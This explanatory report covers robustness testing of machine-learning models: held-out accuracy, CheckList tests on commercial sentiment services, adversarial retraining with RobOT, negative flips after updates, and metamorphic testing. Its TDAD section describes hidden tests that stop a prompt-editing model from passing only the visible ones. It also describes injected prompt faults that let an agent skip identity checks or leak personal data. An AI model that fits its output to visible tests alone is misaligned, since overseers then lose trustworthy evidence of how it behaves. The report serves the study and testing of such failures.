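# Testing machine learning models for robustness: test-first methods and what they can assure

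## Robustness, tests and assurance: the basic terms

Robustness testing checks whether a machine learning model still behaves acceptably when its inputs, or the source of those inputs, change in a specified way. Much of its method comes from software engineering, where programmers run a program on chosen inputs, compare the outputs with the results they expected, and treat a suite of passing tests as evidence that the program works. Some write the tests before the program, which is called test-driven development. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2018) describes ordinary software as the product of deduction, because programmers write the rules as code, and learned software as the product of induction, because an algorithm infers the rules from data. Anyone testing a learned model therefore has to ask how much evidence a passing suite still provides.

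An airline might use software to sort customers' messages into negative, neutral and positive, so that complaints reach staff first. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested models on this kind of message. For example, a model should label "That cabin crew is extraordinary" positive, "I despised that aircraft" negative, and "The company is Australian" neutral. They tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and two research language models, BERT and RoBERTa, whose final training was on movie reviews. The tests date from 2019 and 2020, so the scores are no guide to current products, but they illustrate some rather abstract definitions with numbers.

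### A model as a function fitted to examples

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For the airline, x is the text of a message and f(x) is one of the three labels. The classifier computes the label through a long series of arithmetic operations that depend on adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A language model has many millions of them.

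Training sets those numbers using messages that people have already labelled, the training data. A loss function measures how far the model's outputs are from those labels, and an optimiser adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many rounds the loss stops falling much, and the function with its final weights is the model. Engineers fix some settings before training begins, such as the number of layers in the network. They choose their values by comparing trained models on a second labelled set, the validation data.

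A model with enough weights can memorise the peculiarities of its training examples, so a low training loss is little evidence that it will do well on new ones. Engineers therefore keep back some labelled messages, called the held-out set, and don't use them for training or choosing settings. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, treats such a set as a simulation of future data. Its quality as a simulation depends on the sample. If the airline labels messages from one quiet spring and splits them at random, the held-out messages will also come from that spring. Testing on them guards against memorising but doesn't show how the model will handle messages from a winter of cancelled flights.

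Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) observe in *Software Testing for Machine Learning* that machine learning researchers use "testing" to mean estimating accuracy on data like the held-out set, while software testers mean a wider check of behaviour against requirements. In this report, a test is a check with an expected result, and measuring accuracy on the held-out set is not called testing.

### The failure rate and its distribution

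Let D be a probability distribution over messages, that is, a statement of how likely each possible message is to arrive. The failure rate of the model is

p = P(f(x) is wrong), for x drawn from D.

Zhang and colleagues define correctness as the probability that the model's label matches the true one, so p is 1 minus correctness. Nobody can compute p exactly, because D includes messages that customers have not written yet. If the model mislabels k of m held-out messages, the estimate of p is k/m.

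The formula has two ingredients, f and D, and a change in either one can change p. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the airline's model mislabels 2% of messages without a negation and 40% of messages with one. If one message in ten contains a negation, then

p = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.058.

Now the airline adds a web form that asks "What was not as you expected?", and half of all messages contain a negation. The same arithmetic gives a failure rate of 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.21, more than triple the earlier rate, although the model's weights have not changed. A claim such as "the model is 94% accurate" is therefore incomplete without a description of the messages it applies to.

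Ribeiro and colleagues measured something close to this by comparing the research models' accuracy on movie reviews with their results on short generated sentences in which neutral words separate the negation from the praise. One example is "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great."

| Model | Errors, all movie reviews | Errors, reviews containing a negation | Errors, generated negation sentences |
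|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7.3% | 8.5% | 74.0% |
| RoBERTa | 5.2% | 6.1% | 30.2% |

The middle column is a problem for anyone who relies on held-out accuracy. Negations appeared in 18% of the reviews, and the models handled most of them, but they failed on one simple form of negation so often that they were useless for it. Some of the increase in failures may come from stricter marking, because the models could answer "neutral" on the generated sentences, which counted as wrong, while the reviews had only two labels. Marking seems very unlikely to account for all of BERT's 74%.

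### Robustness to what, and by how much

The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, defines robustness in its standard glossary as the degree to which a system can function correctly given invalid inputs or "stressful environmental conditions", as quoted by Zhang and colleagues. This is a fair description of the idea, but a tester cannot use it as a test because it doesn't specify which inputs and conditions to try, or how correctly the system must function.

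Zhang and colleagues define robustness more exactly, in two ways. The general definition is the difference between a system's correctness before and after some disturbance. If a model labels 94% of messages correctly, and 89% after someone introduces a typing error into each, the loss is five percentage points. The second definition, local adversarial robustness, concerns a single input x. A model f is robust at x, within a distance δ, if f(x′) = f(x) for every altered input x′ no further than δ from x. The first definition averages over many inputs and can hide a few terrible cases, while the second allows no exceptions within the chosen distance.

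Neither definition is enough alone. A program that labels every message "negative" satisfies the second at every input and every distance, but is useless to the airline. A more useful definition of robustness is keeping acceptable behaviour under a stated range of changes to the input or its source. Someone therefore has to specify both what counts as acceptable and what may change.

Ribeiro and colleagues altered real airline tweets in ways that should not affect the sentiment. They counted a failure only when the predicted label changed and the model's probability also moved by more than 0.1, which is the tolerance for one message. When they added random web addresses and user names, Amazon's service failed on 24.8% of cases and Google's on 13.4%. When they swapped one place name for another, Google's failed on 20.8% and Amazon's on 14.8%. Which service was more robust therefore depends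 on the type of change.

A testable claim for the airline could be that, on English messages like last month's, swapping two adjacent letters turns a correct label into a wrong one in at most 2% of cases. This claim specifies the messages, the change and the tolerance, so a tester could show within a week if it is false. No test could contradict the claim "The model is robust", because it specifies neither a change nor a tolerance.

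### The parts of a software test

A test case has an input, an expected result and a verdict of pass or fail, set by a rule fixed beforehand. For the airline, one input is "The food is not poor." The expected result is positive or neutral, so the verdict is fail if the model returns negative. The test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right, here a person who reads English. Google's service failed on 54.2% of sentences of this type.

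Programmers distinguish tests partly by the code being tested and partly by the purpose of the test. The IEEE Computer Society's *Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge* (2024) classifies unit and integration tests by their target, and regression tests by their objective.

- A unit test checks one small piece alone. The airline might check that the function which removes web addresses from a message leaves the other words intact.
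- An integration test checks that pieces work together. A tester sends in a complaint at one end and looks for it in the complaints queue at the other.
- A regression test checks, after a change, that behaviour which used to be correct still is. It can rerun unit tests, integration tests or both.

The airline can apply all three to the code around its model with little adjustment. The model itself is harder to divide. Ribeiro and colleagues note that developers rarely build modern language models one component at a time, so there is no "negation module" to test alone. They instead use a set of simple sentences aimed at one capability, such as negation. The set has a narrow purpose, like a unit test, but it tests the whole model.

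Regression testing matters more for a model than for most programs. A programmer who edits one function can often work out which other functions depend on it. Retraining the airline's model on a thousand extra complaints can shift all of its weights and change how it labels messages that have nothing to do with complaints.

### Faults and failures

A failure is a wrong output. The textbook chapter *Failures, Errors, and Faults* defines it as any behaviour of a program that contradicts its specification. A fault is the defect that leads to the failure. According to the chapter, a fault is harder to define because saying what a part should have been requires detailed knowledge of the design. The definition of a software fault in Electropedia, an online engineering vocabulary, allows for a fault that lies dormant until something triggers it, so a fault can exist before any failure occurs.

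Suppose a programmer had written the airline's classifier by hand, with a list of unpleasant words and a line of code that deletes short words such as "not" before checking the list. The classifier would label "The food is not poor" as negative. The programmer could step through the run, see that line delete "not", and fix the line. Someone can state what each line is supposed to do, so it is possible to identify a line as wrong.

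A failing test on a learned model cannot be traced to a specific fault in this way. A very large number of weights help produce the label, and nobody specified what value any of them should have. Ben Braiek and Khomh likewise point out that no oracle exists for the estimated parameters, so an engineer cannot check them one by one. Many different adjustments, each spread across many weights, would correct the answer to this sentence but also disturb the answers to others, so singling out one weight as the fault would be arbitrary.

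Zhang and colleagues trace a model's faults to the data, the learning program (the code that carries out the training) and the framework (the underlying software library), so an engineer has to look for them there. Causes can also combine, so with n possible faults in the data and m in the model, Ben Braiek and Khomh count n × m possibilities to search, excluding mistakes in the code.

The cause of a test failure is sometimes easy to find. BERT mislabelled 94.6% of short neutral sentences and RoBERTa 81.8%, while none of the commercial services went above 7.6%. Ribeiro and colleagues explain that the two research models had been trained only on reviews labelled positive or negative. For the airline's purposes, the fault is in the training data, and the obvious remedy is to add neutral examples and retrain.

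### Dijkstra's dictum and what assurance adds

Dijkstra (1970) made the best-known statement of the limits of testing in *Notes on Structured Programming*, where he concluded that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. It has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. A tester can therefore try only a negligible fraction of them and may miss whole classes of critical cases.

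Taken literally, the dictum is too strong. If a function has only a few possible inputs, testers can try them all, and a passing test does show that the function is correct on the input tried, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. Neither exception helps the airline much, because there are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of just twenty lower-case letters, a trillion times as many as Dijkstra's multiplications.

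Microsoft's sentiment service illustrates the dictum. Its team already used public benchmarks and its own focused ones, including one for negation, and added new examples after each round of fixes. Ribeiro and colleagues then spent about five hours with the team, which devised some 30 tests. The team had time to implement about 20, which exposed many bugs it had not known about.

Dijkstra's solution was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box. Programmers should give a program a structure that people can reason about, then use that structure to demonstrate that the program is correct. This works poorly for machine learning models. Engineers can read every weight in a model, but an optimiser set those weights without regard for whether a person could follow the reasoning. The goal also can't be to show that there are no bugs, because the airline already knows that its model mislabels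 some messages. It needs to know how often the model fails, on which messages, and with what consequences.

Dijkstra also held that a programmer must both write a correct program and demonstrate convincingly that it is correct. Assurance broadens this idea to justified confidence in a claim about how a system will behave in its conditions of use, meaning the stated range of situations in which it is meant to work. A test result records what happened on certain inputs. Assurance also includes the claim itself, the reasons to think the tested inputs represent the untested ones, and the assumptions behind those reasons.

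If the model labels 970 of 1,000 held-out messages correctly, that is a result. The statement that it will mislabel no more than 5% of English messages to this airline next month is a claim. To support the claim with the result, the airline has to argue that the 1,000 messages were a fair sample, that the people who labelled them were right, that next month's messages will resemble them, and that the model in service is the one it tested. If a strike then brings in many sarcastic messages, the test result is still correct but no longer supports the claim.

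## Writing the tests before building the model

Test-driven development (TDD) is a cycle of three steps, which programmers call red, green and refactor. The airline could use TDD to write its function for removing web addresses from messages.

1. Red: the programmer writes a test whose input is a complaint ending in a web address, and whose expected result is the same complaint without the address. The function does not exist yet, so the test fails.
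2. Green: the programmer writes just enough code to make the test pass.
3. Refactor: the programmer tidies the code, perhaps by merging two lines that do the same job, and reruns all the tests to check that they still pass.

The cycle then starts again with another requirement, such as a message containing two addresses. Seeing the test fail is part of the method, because a test that passes before the code exists cannot be checking that code. The failure must also have the right cause. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes failures caused by the missing behaviour from those caused by a broken test or a badly configured computer.

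Evidence is mixed on whether writing tests first produces better software. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) cites some studies in which test-driven development (TDD) improved code quality and productivity, and others in which productivity stayed the same or fell. The results may differ partly because some of the studies observed developers with little experience of TDD.

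The airline can start the same cycle with its sentiment model. If the model labels "The food is not poor" as negative, the test fails, which is the red step. The green step is harder because an engineer can't fix the model by writing a line of code. They can add several hundred labelled sentences with negations and retrain, but cannot know in advance whether that will be enough. Refactoring has no safe equivalent. A careful programmer can tidy ordinary code without changing what it does. With a model, repeating the same training on the same data may produce a very different result, as Panichella and Liem (2021) point out in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*

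### What "test-first" can mean for a learned model

Panichella and Liem suggest that ordinary training already resembles TDD. In their analogy, the training algorithm is the programmer, the model is the program, and each training example is a test case whose label is the expected result. On this view, an airline with 50,000 labelled messages has 50,000 tests before it has a model. An untrained model fails too many of the tests, so the algorithm revises it to pass more of them and stops when the model no longer improves or reaches a chosen threshold.

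Panichella and Liem also explain where the analogy fails. A programmer wants every test to pass, but an engineer does not want a model to fit 100% of its training data, because that implies overfitting. The analogy also makes it unclear what counts as the program and what counts as a test. When the airline adds negation sentences to the training data to repair its model, it is adding tests, and the algorithm then fits the model to them.

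"Test-first" can also mean writing behavioural acceptance tests before training and keeping them out of the training data. An acceptance test checks whether a finished system does what its users need. The airline's customer service team might write 200 short sentences with negations and decide that the model must label at least 190 of them correctly. Setting the pass mark before training prevents anyone from choosing one later to suit the finished model. But the engineers still train the model as they would have without the tests, and only then find out whether it passes. Liang and colleagues call this evaluation-only testing and distinguish it from TDD.

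The closest equivalent to test-driven development (TDD) in machine learning is a loop in which engineers, or software acting for them, run the tests, change the system in response to failures, and repeat until the tests pass. They can change the model's weights by retraining it, or change the prompt, the written instructions that a language model receives. Once they have changed the system specifically to pass the tests, those tests are no longer independent evidence.

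The argument that TDD carries over to such systems depends on four assumptions: people can write the requirements as tests, a failing test guides a repair, the repair is local, and a system that passes the tests also works on inputs they don't cover. All four are reasonable for the function that removes web addresses.

### Writing requirements as tests

Requirements about a single sentence, such as "The food is not poor", are easy to write as tests, but general policies are harder. In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, Rehan (2026) describes an agent, a language model that can call software tools to carry out a task. The agent answers questions about company data and should ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. If nobody defines "ambiguous", one test may require the agent to ask what "top customers" means while another requires it to run the query immediately, and no agent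 can pass both. Rehan addresses this by adding concrete examples to the specification.

Writing tests early arguably helps here, because it reveals the contradiction before anyone has built anything. Some requirements are still hard to turn into tests, and Rehan gives "be empathetic" as an example.

Other requirements make sense only for many inputs at once. Panichella and Liem observe that nobody can tell from a single data point whether a dataset was assembled in a biased way. If the airline wants its model to serve customers who write imperfect English as well as everyone else, it has to compare failure rates for the two groups' messages and decide how large a difference it will accept. The airline can still write this test before training. The premise therefore holds for much of what the airline wants, as long as an agreed tolerance replaces "every test passes" where single errors are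 acceptable.

### From a failing test to a repair

Fixing a fault that a test exposes in ordinary code normally improves the program. In *RobOT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue that this is not guaranteed for a neural network. Engineers respond to a network's failures by retraining it, and retraining on a particular failing input may not make the model more robust. RobOT is their method for finding failing inputs that do make the model more robust.

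Its tests are adversarial examples, here images that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier errs although a person would still give the same answer. The method works as a loop:

1. The user sets a required level of robustness, which the program measures as the model's accuracy on adversarial examples made from a separate validation set.
2. The program alters training images until the model mislabels them.
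3. It adds these images to the training data with their correct labels and retrains the model.
4. It measures robustness on the validation set again. The loop ends when the model meets the requirement without losing too much accuracy on unaltered images, or when the testing budget runs out.

The separate validation set is necessary for the same reason as a held-out set. By step 4, the images that exposed the failures have become training examples, and the model may have memorised them.

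To choose useful images, Wang and colleagues look at the training loss. They allow changes up to a distance ε from the original image and compute

FOL = ε × ‖∇L(x)‖

where L(x) is the loss on the altered image x, and ‖∇L(x)‖ is the steepness of the loss at that point. FOL stands for first-order loss. A value near zero means that x is close to a peak, so no small further change would make the error much worse. One of their selection rules takes equal numbers of images with the lowest and highest values, to give the model a mixture of strong and weak attacks.

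The experiments used four collections of small images: handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and everyday objects. In one comparison, RobOT and an older tool, ADAPT, each generated tests for 20 minutes. ADAPT looks for inputs that activate more of a network's neurons. It produced more adversarial examples, an average of 17,864 per collection compared with RobOT's 13,667, but retraining on them improved robustness by only 34.2%, compared with 51.1% for RobOT's. The number of failures a tool finds is therefore a poor guide to how much retraining on them will improve robustness.

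A failing test can guide a repair if someone selects it for that purpose, but the guidance is much vaguer than in ordinary programming because nobody finds out why the model gave the wrong answer.

Engineers get better guidance when a system has parts they can inspect. Kohl and colleagues, who work at BMW and Amazon Web Services, built an agent that helps drivers with their cars and customer accounts. The software records a trace, a log of each step the agent takes. If a customer complains that the agent refused a reasonable request, developers turn the conversation into a failing test, read the trace to see which step went wrong, and change that part. One test sends the agent a request to update a telephone number, then checks that the agent called the right tool with the right number.

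For situations that are hard to reproduce, Kohl and colleagues replace the language model with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared answers. This makes the test repeatable, but the model itself is not tested in those steps, so a pass there shows only that the surrounding code works. They report from their own experience that they diagnosed faults faster, and acknowledge that they have no quantitative comparison with development without these tests.

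### Repairs that break other behaviour

Retraining can disturb behaviour that has nothing to do with the repair, and researchers measure the damage by counting flips. A negative flip is an input that the old model labelled correctly and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. Over any fixed set of inputs,

new accuracy − old accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate.

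Suppose the airline compares two models on 10,000 messages, and the new one corrects 300 of the old one's errors but makes 200 new ones. Accuracy rises by one percentage point, but that average doesn't show that the new model fails on 200 messages the old one handled correctly.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured how common negative flips are in image classification. They compared two networks with the same design and training data that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If the old network is right and the new one wrong on half of those images, replacing one with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of all images, with no change in accuracy. Even an upgrade from AlexNet, an early network, to the far more accurate ResNet-152 caused negative flips on 3% of images.

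The loss function measures average error, regardless of which images the model gets wrong. Very different weights can give the same average error, and separate training runs can end with very different weights.

Yan and colleagues then tried three ways to reduce the flips. They gave extra weight in training to the images that the old model had labelled correctly. They also tried focal distillation, which penalised the new model for moving away from the old model's outputs, with a heavier penalty on those same images. Finally, they replaced both models with ensembles, groups of networks whose outputs are averaged. The results below are for networks of the same design, trained twice on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

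| Method | Error of new model | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Extra weight on images the old model got right | 29.34% | 5.72% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Ensembles | 25.98% | 1.70% |

Extra weighting, the simplest remedy, is unreliable. On a second collection of photographs, of plants and animals, it increased the negative flip rate from 7.77% to 11.07% and made the new model less accurate. Focal distillation reduced negative flips on both collections but slightly increased the error. The ensembles did best, but they had about 16 times as many parameters, and Yan and colleagues consider them too resource-intensive for large-scale use.

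*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) suggests interpreting these figures by dividing the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate. For ordinary training, this gives 6.44 / 30.29, or about 21%, so roughly one in five of the new model's errors is one the old model did not make.

The airline's plan to repair the model by adding negation sentences and retraining carries this risk. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) considers this kind of update, in which engineers continue training an existing model on the old and new data together. Performance improves, but the negative flip rate is high. An update can damage robustness in the same way, and *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls such losses robustness negative flips.

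Language models show the same effect. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In five updates, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Each new version failed on 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved, or at least 8% of them. The samples are small, with one answer per problem, and the models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the exact rates may not carry over.

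Testers cannot catch every negative flip by rechecking only the inputs on which the old model was unsure. Sheng and Lu found that the old model's low confidence explains only part of the pattern, and less of it on harder tasks. They compared several other warning signs, such as how far the update had shifted the model's output probabilities, and none worked best for every task and every update. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) also notes that flips can occur on inputs that a model handles with high confidence. It describes a trade-off in which an adjustment that protects old categories may make the model worse at learning new ones.

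Of the four premises, locality has the weakest support. After retraining the model to fix its errors on negation, the airline has to rerun all its tests, including those unrelated to negation. It should also run the old and new models on the same large set of labelled messages and look at each message on which the new model does worse.

### Passing beyond the tests

RobOT's validation set protects against memorised images, but not against a model that has learned to resist only one kind of attack. In some of the experiments, the same two attack methods supplied both the retraining images and the validation examples. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested the retrained models on altered images from three other tools, and robustness fell by 18.6%, 26.4% and 23.1% on average. On the everyday objects, the models labelled only 14% to 19% of these images correctly, depending on the tool. Retraining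 had improved the models on new images with familiar alterations, but only part of that improvement carried over to unfamiliar ones.

Rehan's method for building agents, TDAD, addresses the same problem with hidden tests. It leaves the language model's weights alone and changes only the prompt and the descriptions of the tools that the agent can use. An engineer writes a specification that lists the tools, the policies in order of priority, and a decision tree stating what the agent should do in each situation. Four roles then share the work, and a language model plays each of them:

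- TestSmith turns the specification into tests.
- PromptSmith edits the prompt until the agent passes the tests that PromptSmith can see.
- The Built Agent is the product itself, which follows the finished prompt.
- MutationSmith puts deliberate faults into the finished prompt, to find out whether the tests would notice them.

PromptSmith runs the visible tests, groups the failures by cause, makes the smallest edit to the prompt that deals with the largest group, and runs the tests again. It repeats this for at most six rounds. When fewer than ten tests fail, it can make up to eight quicker attempts that rerun only those tests. If every visible test passes, the prompt has "compiled", a term Rehan borrows loosely from programming.

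Between 30% and 60% of the tests stay hidden from PromptSmith, in storage that it cannot open. For each branch of the decision tree, the basic test is visible, and the hidden tests include rewordings of the request, values exactly at a limit, and pairs of inputs that should lead to related results. Without hidden tests, PromptSmith could write a prompt that handles the visible examples and little else.

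The faulted prompts check the tests themselves. One fault lets the agent act without verifying the customer's identity, and another lets it reveal personal data on request. MutationSmith first confirms that the fault changes the agent's behaviour, and the software then counts how many of the faulted prompts fail at least one visible test. About 13% of the intended faults never took effect, and Rehan left them out of the count, which may make the tests look more effective than they are.

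Rehan tried the method on four agents, for customer support, data analysis, computer incidents and expense claims. Each agent had an original specification and a revised one with two or three coordinated changes, such as a new tool or a stricter policy. Rehan ran each version three times, for a total of 24 trials. Work on a revised specification started from the first version's prompt, and PromptSmith had access only to the new tests. Rehan then checked whether behaviour that should have stayed the same had changed.

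| Agent | First version: runs compiled | First version: hidden tests passed | Changed version: runs compiled | Changed version: hidden tests passed | Earlier behaviour preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 3 of 3 | 97.6% | 2 of 3 | 62.5% | 94.2% |
| Data analysis | 3 of 3 | 96.6% | 2 of 3 | 88.3% | 98.7% |
| Computer incidents | 2 of 3 | 95.2% | 2 of 3 | 80.3% | 97.3% |
| Expense claims | 3 of 3 | 99.2% | 1 of 3 | 81.8% | 100% |
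| All | 11 of 12 | 97.3% | 7 of 12 | 77.7% | 97.2% |

The results for the first versions are good. The visible tests caught 86% to 100% of the active faults, depending on the agent, and a typical run cost two or three dollars. The changed versions are a better test of the method because real requirements keep changing, and their results are much weaker. Both customer support agents in the 62.5% figure had passed every visible test. The lowest hidden pass rate in any successful run was 51.1%. Rehan counts that agent as usable because it passed a majority of the hidden tests, which seems generous for software that has to protect customers' personal data.

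All these percentages cover only successful runs. Counting the five failed runs on changed specifications as zero would lower the average hidden pass rate from 78% to 45%. That would be too harsh, because usable logs from three of them show that they passed 96% to 98% of their visible tests. But a team that adopts the method would also have to deal with failed runs.

In some failed runs, getting one test to pass made another fail, and repairing the second made the first fail again. Rehan attributes this pattern to conflicting tests caused by ambiguous wording in the specification. The pattern also shows that editing a prompt to change one behaviour can change others, although 97% of the earlier behaviour survived in the runs that succeeded.

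The hidden tests are not fully independent of the visible tests, because TestSmith writes both from its reading of the specification and a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played every role. If that model misinterprets a policy, the same error can enter the visible tests, the prompt and the hidden tests, and the agent will pass. Using different models for different roles might reduce this risk, but Rehan did not try it.

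The trials also cannot show which parts of the method matter, because Rehan did not test any safeguard alone or compare TDAD with other ways of improving prompts. Liang and colleagues raise the related problem that tests in this kind of research give a language model extra information about what people want, so an improvement may come from that information rather than from working test-first.

### What teams test in practice

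Studies of real projects suggest that teams test the code around a model more thoroughly than the model's behaviour. For *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2023) read the test files of 11 open-source projects by hand. A large share of the testing took place during model training and feature engineering, the stage at which engineers prepare the input data. They identified 17 properties that the tests covered, but developers frequently tested only 20% to 30% of them, including correctness, consistency and efficiency. Tests of bias and fairness accounted for 6% in recommendation systems and 3.9% in computer vision, and tests of security and privacy for 2% or less.

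A larger study by Cannavale, Pontillo and colleagues, *Understanding Machine Learning Testing in Practice*, started from 398 open-source projects and found 2,018 machine learning test files in 146 of them. Smoke testing, which checks that the software runs without crashing, was the main approach in 46.2% of the files. Metamorphic testing, which compares a model's outputs on related inputs, was the main approach in 3.3%, and adversarial testing in one file.

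These percentages are approximate because a language model selected and labeled the files. In a check of 35 files, its labels matched the researchers' in only 17. Many of the mismatches were between overlapping categories, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single percentage.

Some of the files contain tests that a programmer could easily have written before the code. One checks that a network's weights change after a single training step. Another applies the training-data analogy by training a model on a small dataset and requiring a score of at least 0.9 on that same data. TDD suits such tests well because they have a clear expected result and a failure usually points to a mistake in the training program. Neither study can establish how often developers write tests first, because a finished test file does not show whether the test or the code came first.

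Cannavale and colleagues also surveyed 100 practitioners, who reported using these methods more than the files suggest. Three quarters said they used metamorphic testing at least about once a month, and 59% said they used adversarial testing that often. Most respondents worked in industry, where practice may differ from open-source projects, and people may overstate how often they use methods they think they should use. As obstacles, 78% agreed that thorough testing takes too much computing power, and 77% that they lacked a clear and reliable way to decide whether an output was right.

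## Deciding what the right output is

Every test needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether an output is right. Software testers call the lack of a reliable one the oracle problem. Nobody has written down the right answer for most of the inputs a model will receive. The airline may have labels for 50,000 old messages, but it has none for the messages customers will send next year or for the altered copies that a robustness test produces.

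The simplest solution is to pay people to label examples. Once someone has recorded y(x), the correct label for message x, a program can check whether f(x) = y(x) as often as the airline likes. But labelling is expensive, and people make mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues, who tested the commercial sentiment services, print the example "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes." with the label negative. This is presumably a misprint, but if a test suite contained that label, a model would have to misclassify the message to pass that test.

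### Rules that relate one output to another

A tester who doesn't know the right answer to either of two questions may still know that both should have the same answer. A metamorphic relation is a rule of this kind. It states how outputs should relate when someone changes an input in a known way. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

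Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

If two inputs are related by Rᵢ, their outputs should be related by Rₒ. For a function that squares numbers, one such rule is that the outputs are equal when x₂ = −x₁. A tester can check this without knowing the square of any number. For the airline, Rᵢ might be "x₂ is x₁ with one place name replaced by another", and Rₒ "the labels are the same". Usually a program creates the second input by applying a transformation T to the first, so that x₂ = T(x₁).

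The rule works as an oracle because of a short argument. Suppose the transformation leaves the correct label unchanged, so y(T(x)) = y(x). If the model is right about both messages, then

f(T(x)) = y(T(x)) = y(x) = f(x).

So if the two outputs differ, the model is wrong about at least one of the messages, but the test doesn't show which. In an example from Cho and colleagues, a 2023 version of GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence implied another. It answered "neutral", meaning that the first sentence neither implied nor ruled out the second, but changed its answer to "entailment" after a paraphrase. A person had to work out that "neutral" was correct.

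Metamorphic relations also work outside language. Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Value*, tested a program that plays a strategy game on a map with two lanes. Swapping the lanes should not change the program's estimated chance of winning. They also checked individual predictions against the rules of the game. For example, a player's base can never regain health, so a tester can tell that any prediction that it will is wrong without knowing the correct prediction.

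### CheckList's three types of test

In Ribeiro and colleagues' CheckList method, a tester draws a grid with a row for each capability the model needs, such as handling negation, and a column for each of three types of test, then tries to fill in the cells. In the table, s(x) is the model's sentiment score for a message x, with higher scores for more positive text.

| Type of test | The model passes if | Example for the airline |
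|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | f(x) = y(x) | "I didn't love the food." is negative |
| Invariance | f(T(x)) = f(x) | A message about flying to Cuba keeps its label when "Canada" replaces "Cuba" |
| Directional | s(T(x)) ≤ s(x) + 0.1 | Adding "You are lame." does not make a message more positive |

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known answers. Testers can produce many such inputs from a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}." With 5 negations, 10 verbs and 20 things, the template gives 1,000 sentences, and the tester chooses the label only once because all are negative. In 2019 and 2020, Google's service failed on 76.4% of the sentences from this template.

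Invariance tests need no labels, so the airline can run them on any messages it has. One example is the location-swap test, which Google's service failed in 20.8% of cases.

A directional test states which way the output should move. Some of these tests require a change. If two questions both ask about the population of England and a tester changes the country in one to Turkey, a model that detects duplicate questions must no longer call them duplicates. Other tests only rule out a move in the wrong direction, as in the table. This weaker rule makes sense when the tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet, because a tweet that is already furious may have no room to become more negative. Even so, adding a phrase of this kind raised Google's score by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases and Microsoft's in 0.8%.

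### Whether CheckList helps testers

Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method with two groups of users, including the Microsoft team that found previously unknown bugs in its own service. About half of the team's test ideas were minimum functionality tests, and the rest were split roughly equally between the other two types. Some of the ideas covered language the researchers had not thought of, such as the hashtag "#IHateYou" and complaints that depend on an expectation, like "There was no AC". The team said it would adopt the method. However, the researchers helped write the test code, and no comparison team spent the same five hours looking for bugs another way.

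The other study had a comparison group. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 18 people with experience of language models, 8 from industry and 10 from universities, and gave each two hours to test a version of BERT that detects duplicate questions. One of three equal groups received no guidance, the second received a short description of each capability, and the third received both the descriptions and the template tools. All participants wrote only minimum functionality tests. They rated each bug they found from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (no model with this bug should be in use).

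| Average per participant | No guidance | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated 3 or higher | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the list of capabilities. People without it never tested negation or the order of events. Templates multiplied the number of test cases by about 40 but added less than one serious bug per person, which was less than the variation between participants. The groups were small, and participants rated the bugs they found themselves, although someone who had written none of the tests later gave nearly identical ratings overall. The study supports the claim that a list of things to test helps people find bugs quickly, but it did not examine whether fixing those bugs improved the model.

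### When a rule is wrong or too easy to satisfy

An invariance test requires a transformation that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Swapping "Cuba" for "Canada" normally does not change the sentiment of a message. But if the airline also uses a model to determine which travel documents passengers need, the same swap may rightly change the answer. A metamorphic relation is therefore valid only for a particular task.

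The assumption that changing a place name leaves the correct label unchanged can also fail on some inputs within a task. "The cabin was as cold as Canada" is a complaint, while "The cabin was as cold as Cuba" is more likely a joke. If the model labels both correctly, the test will record a failure, which is a false alarm. The airline can estimate how common false alarms are by asking someone to read 100 altered messages. If the correct label has changed in five of them, even a perfect model would fail about 5% of the tests, and a measured failure rate of 6% would be no cause for concern.

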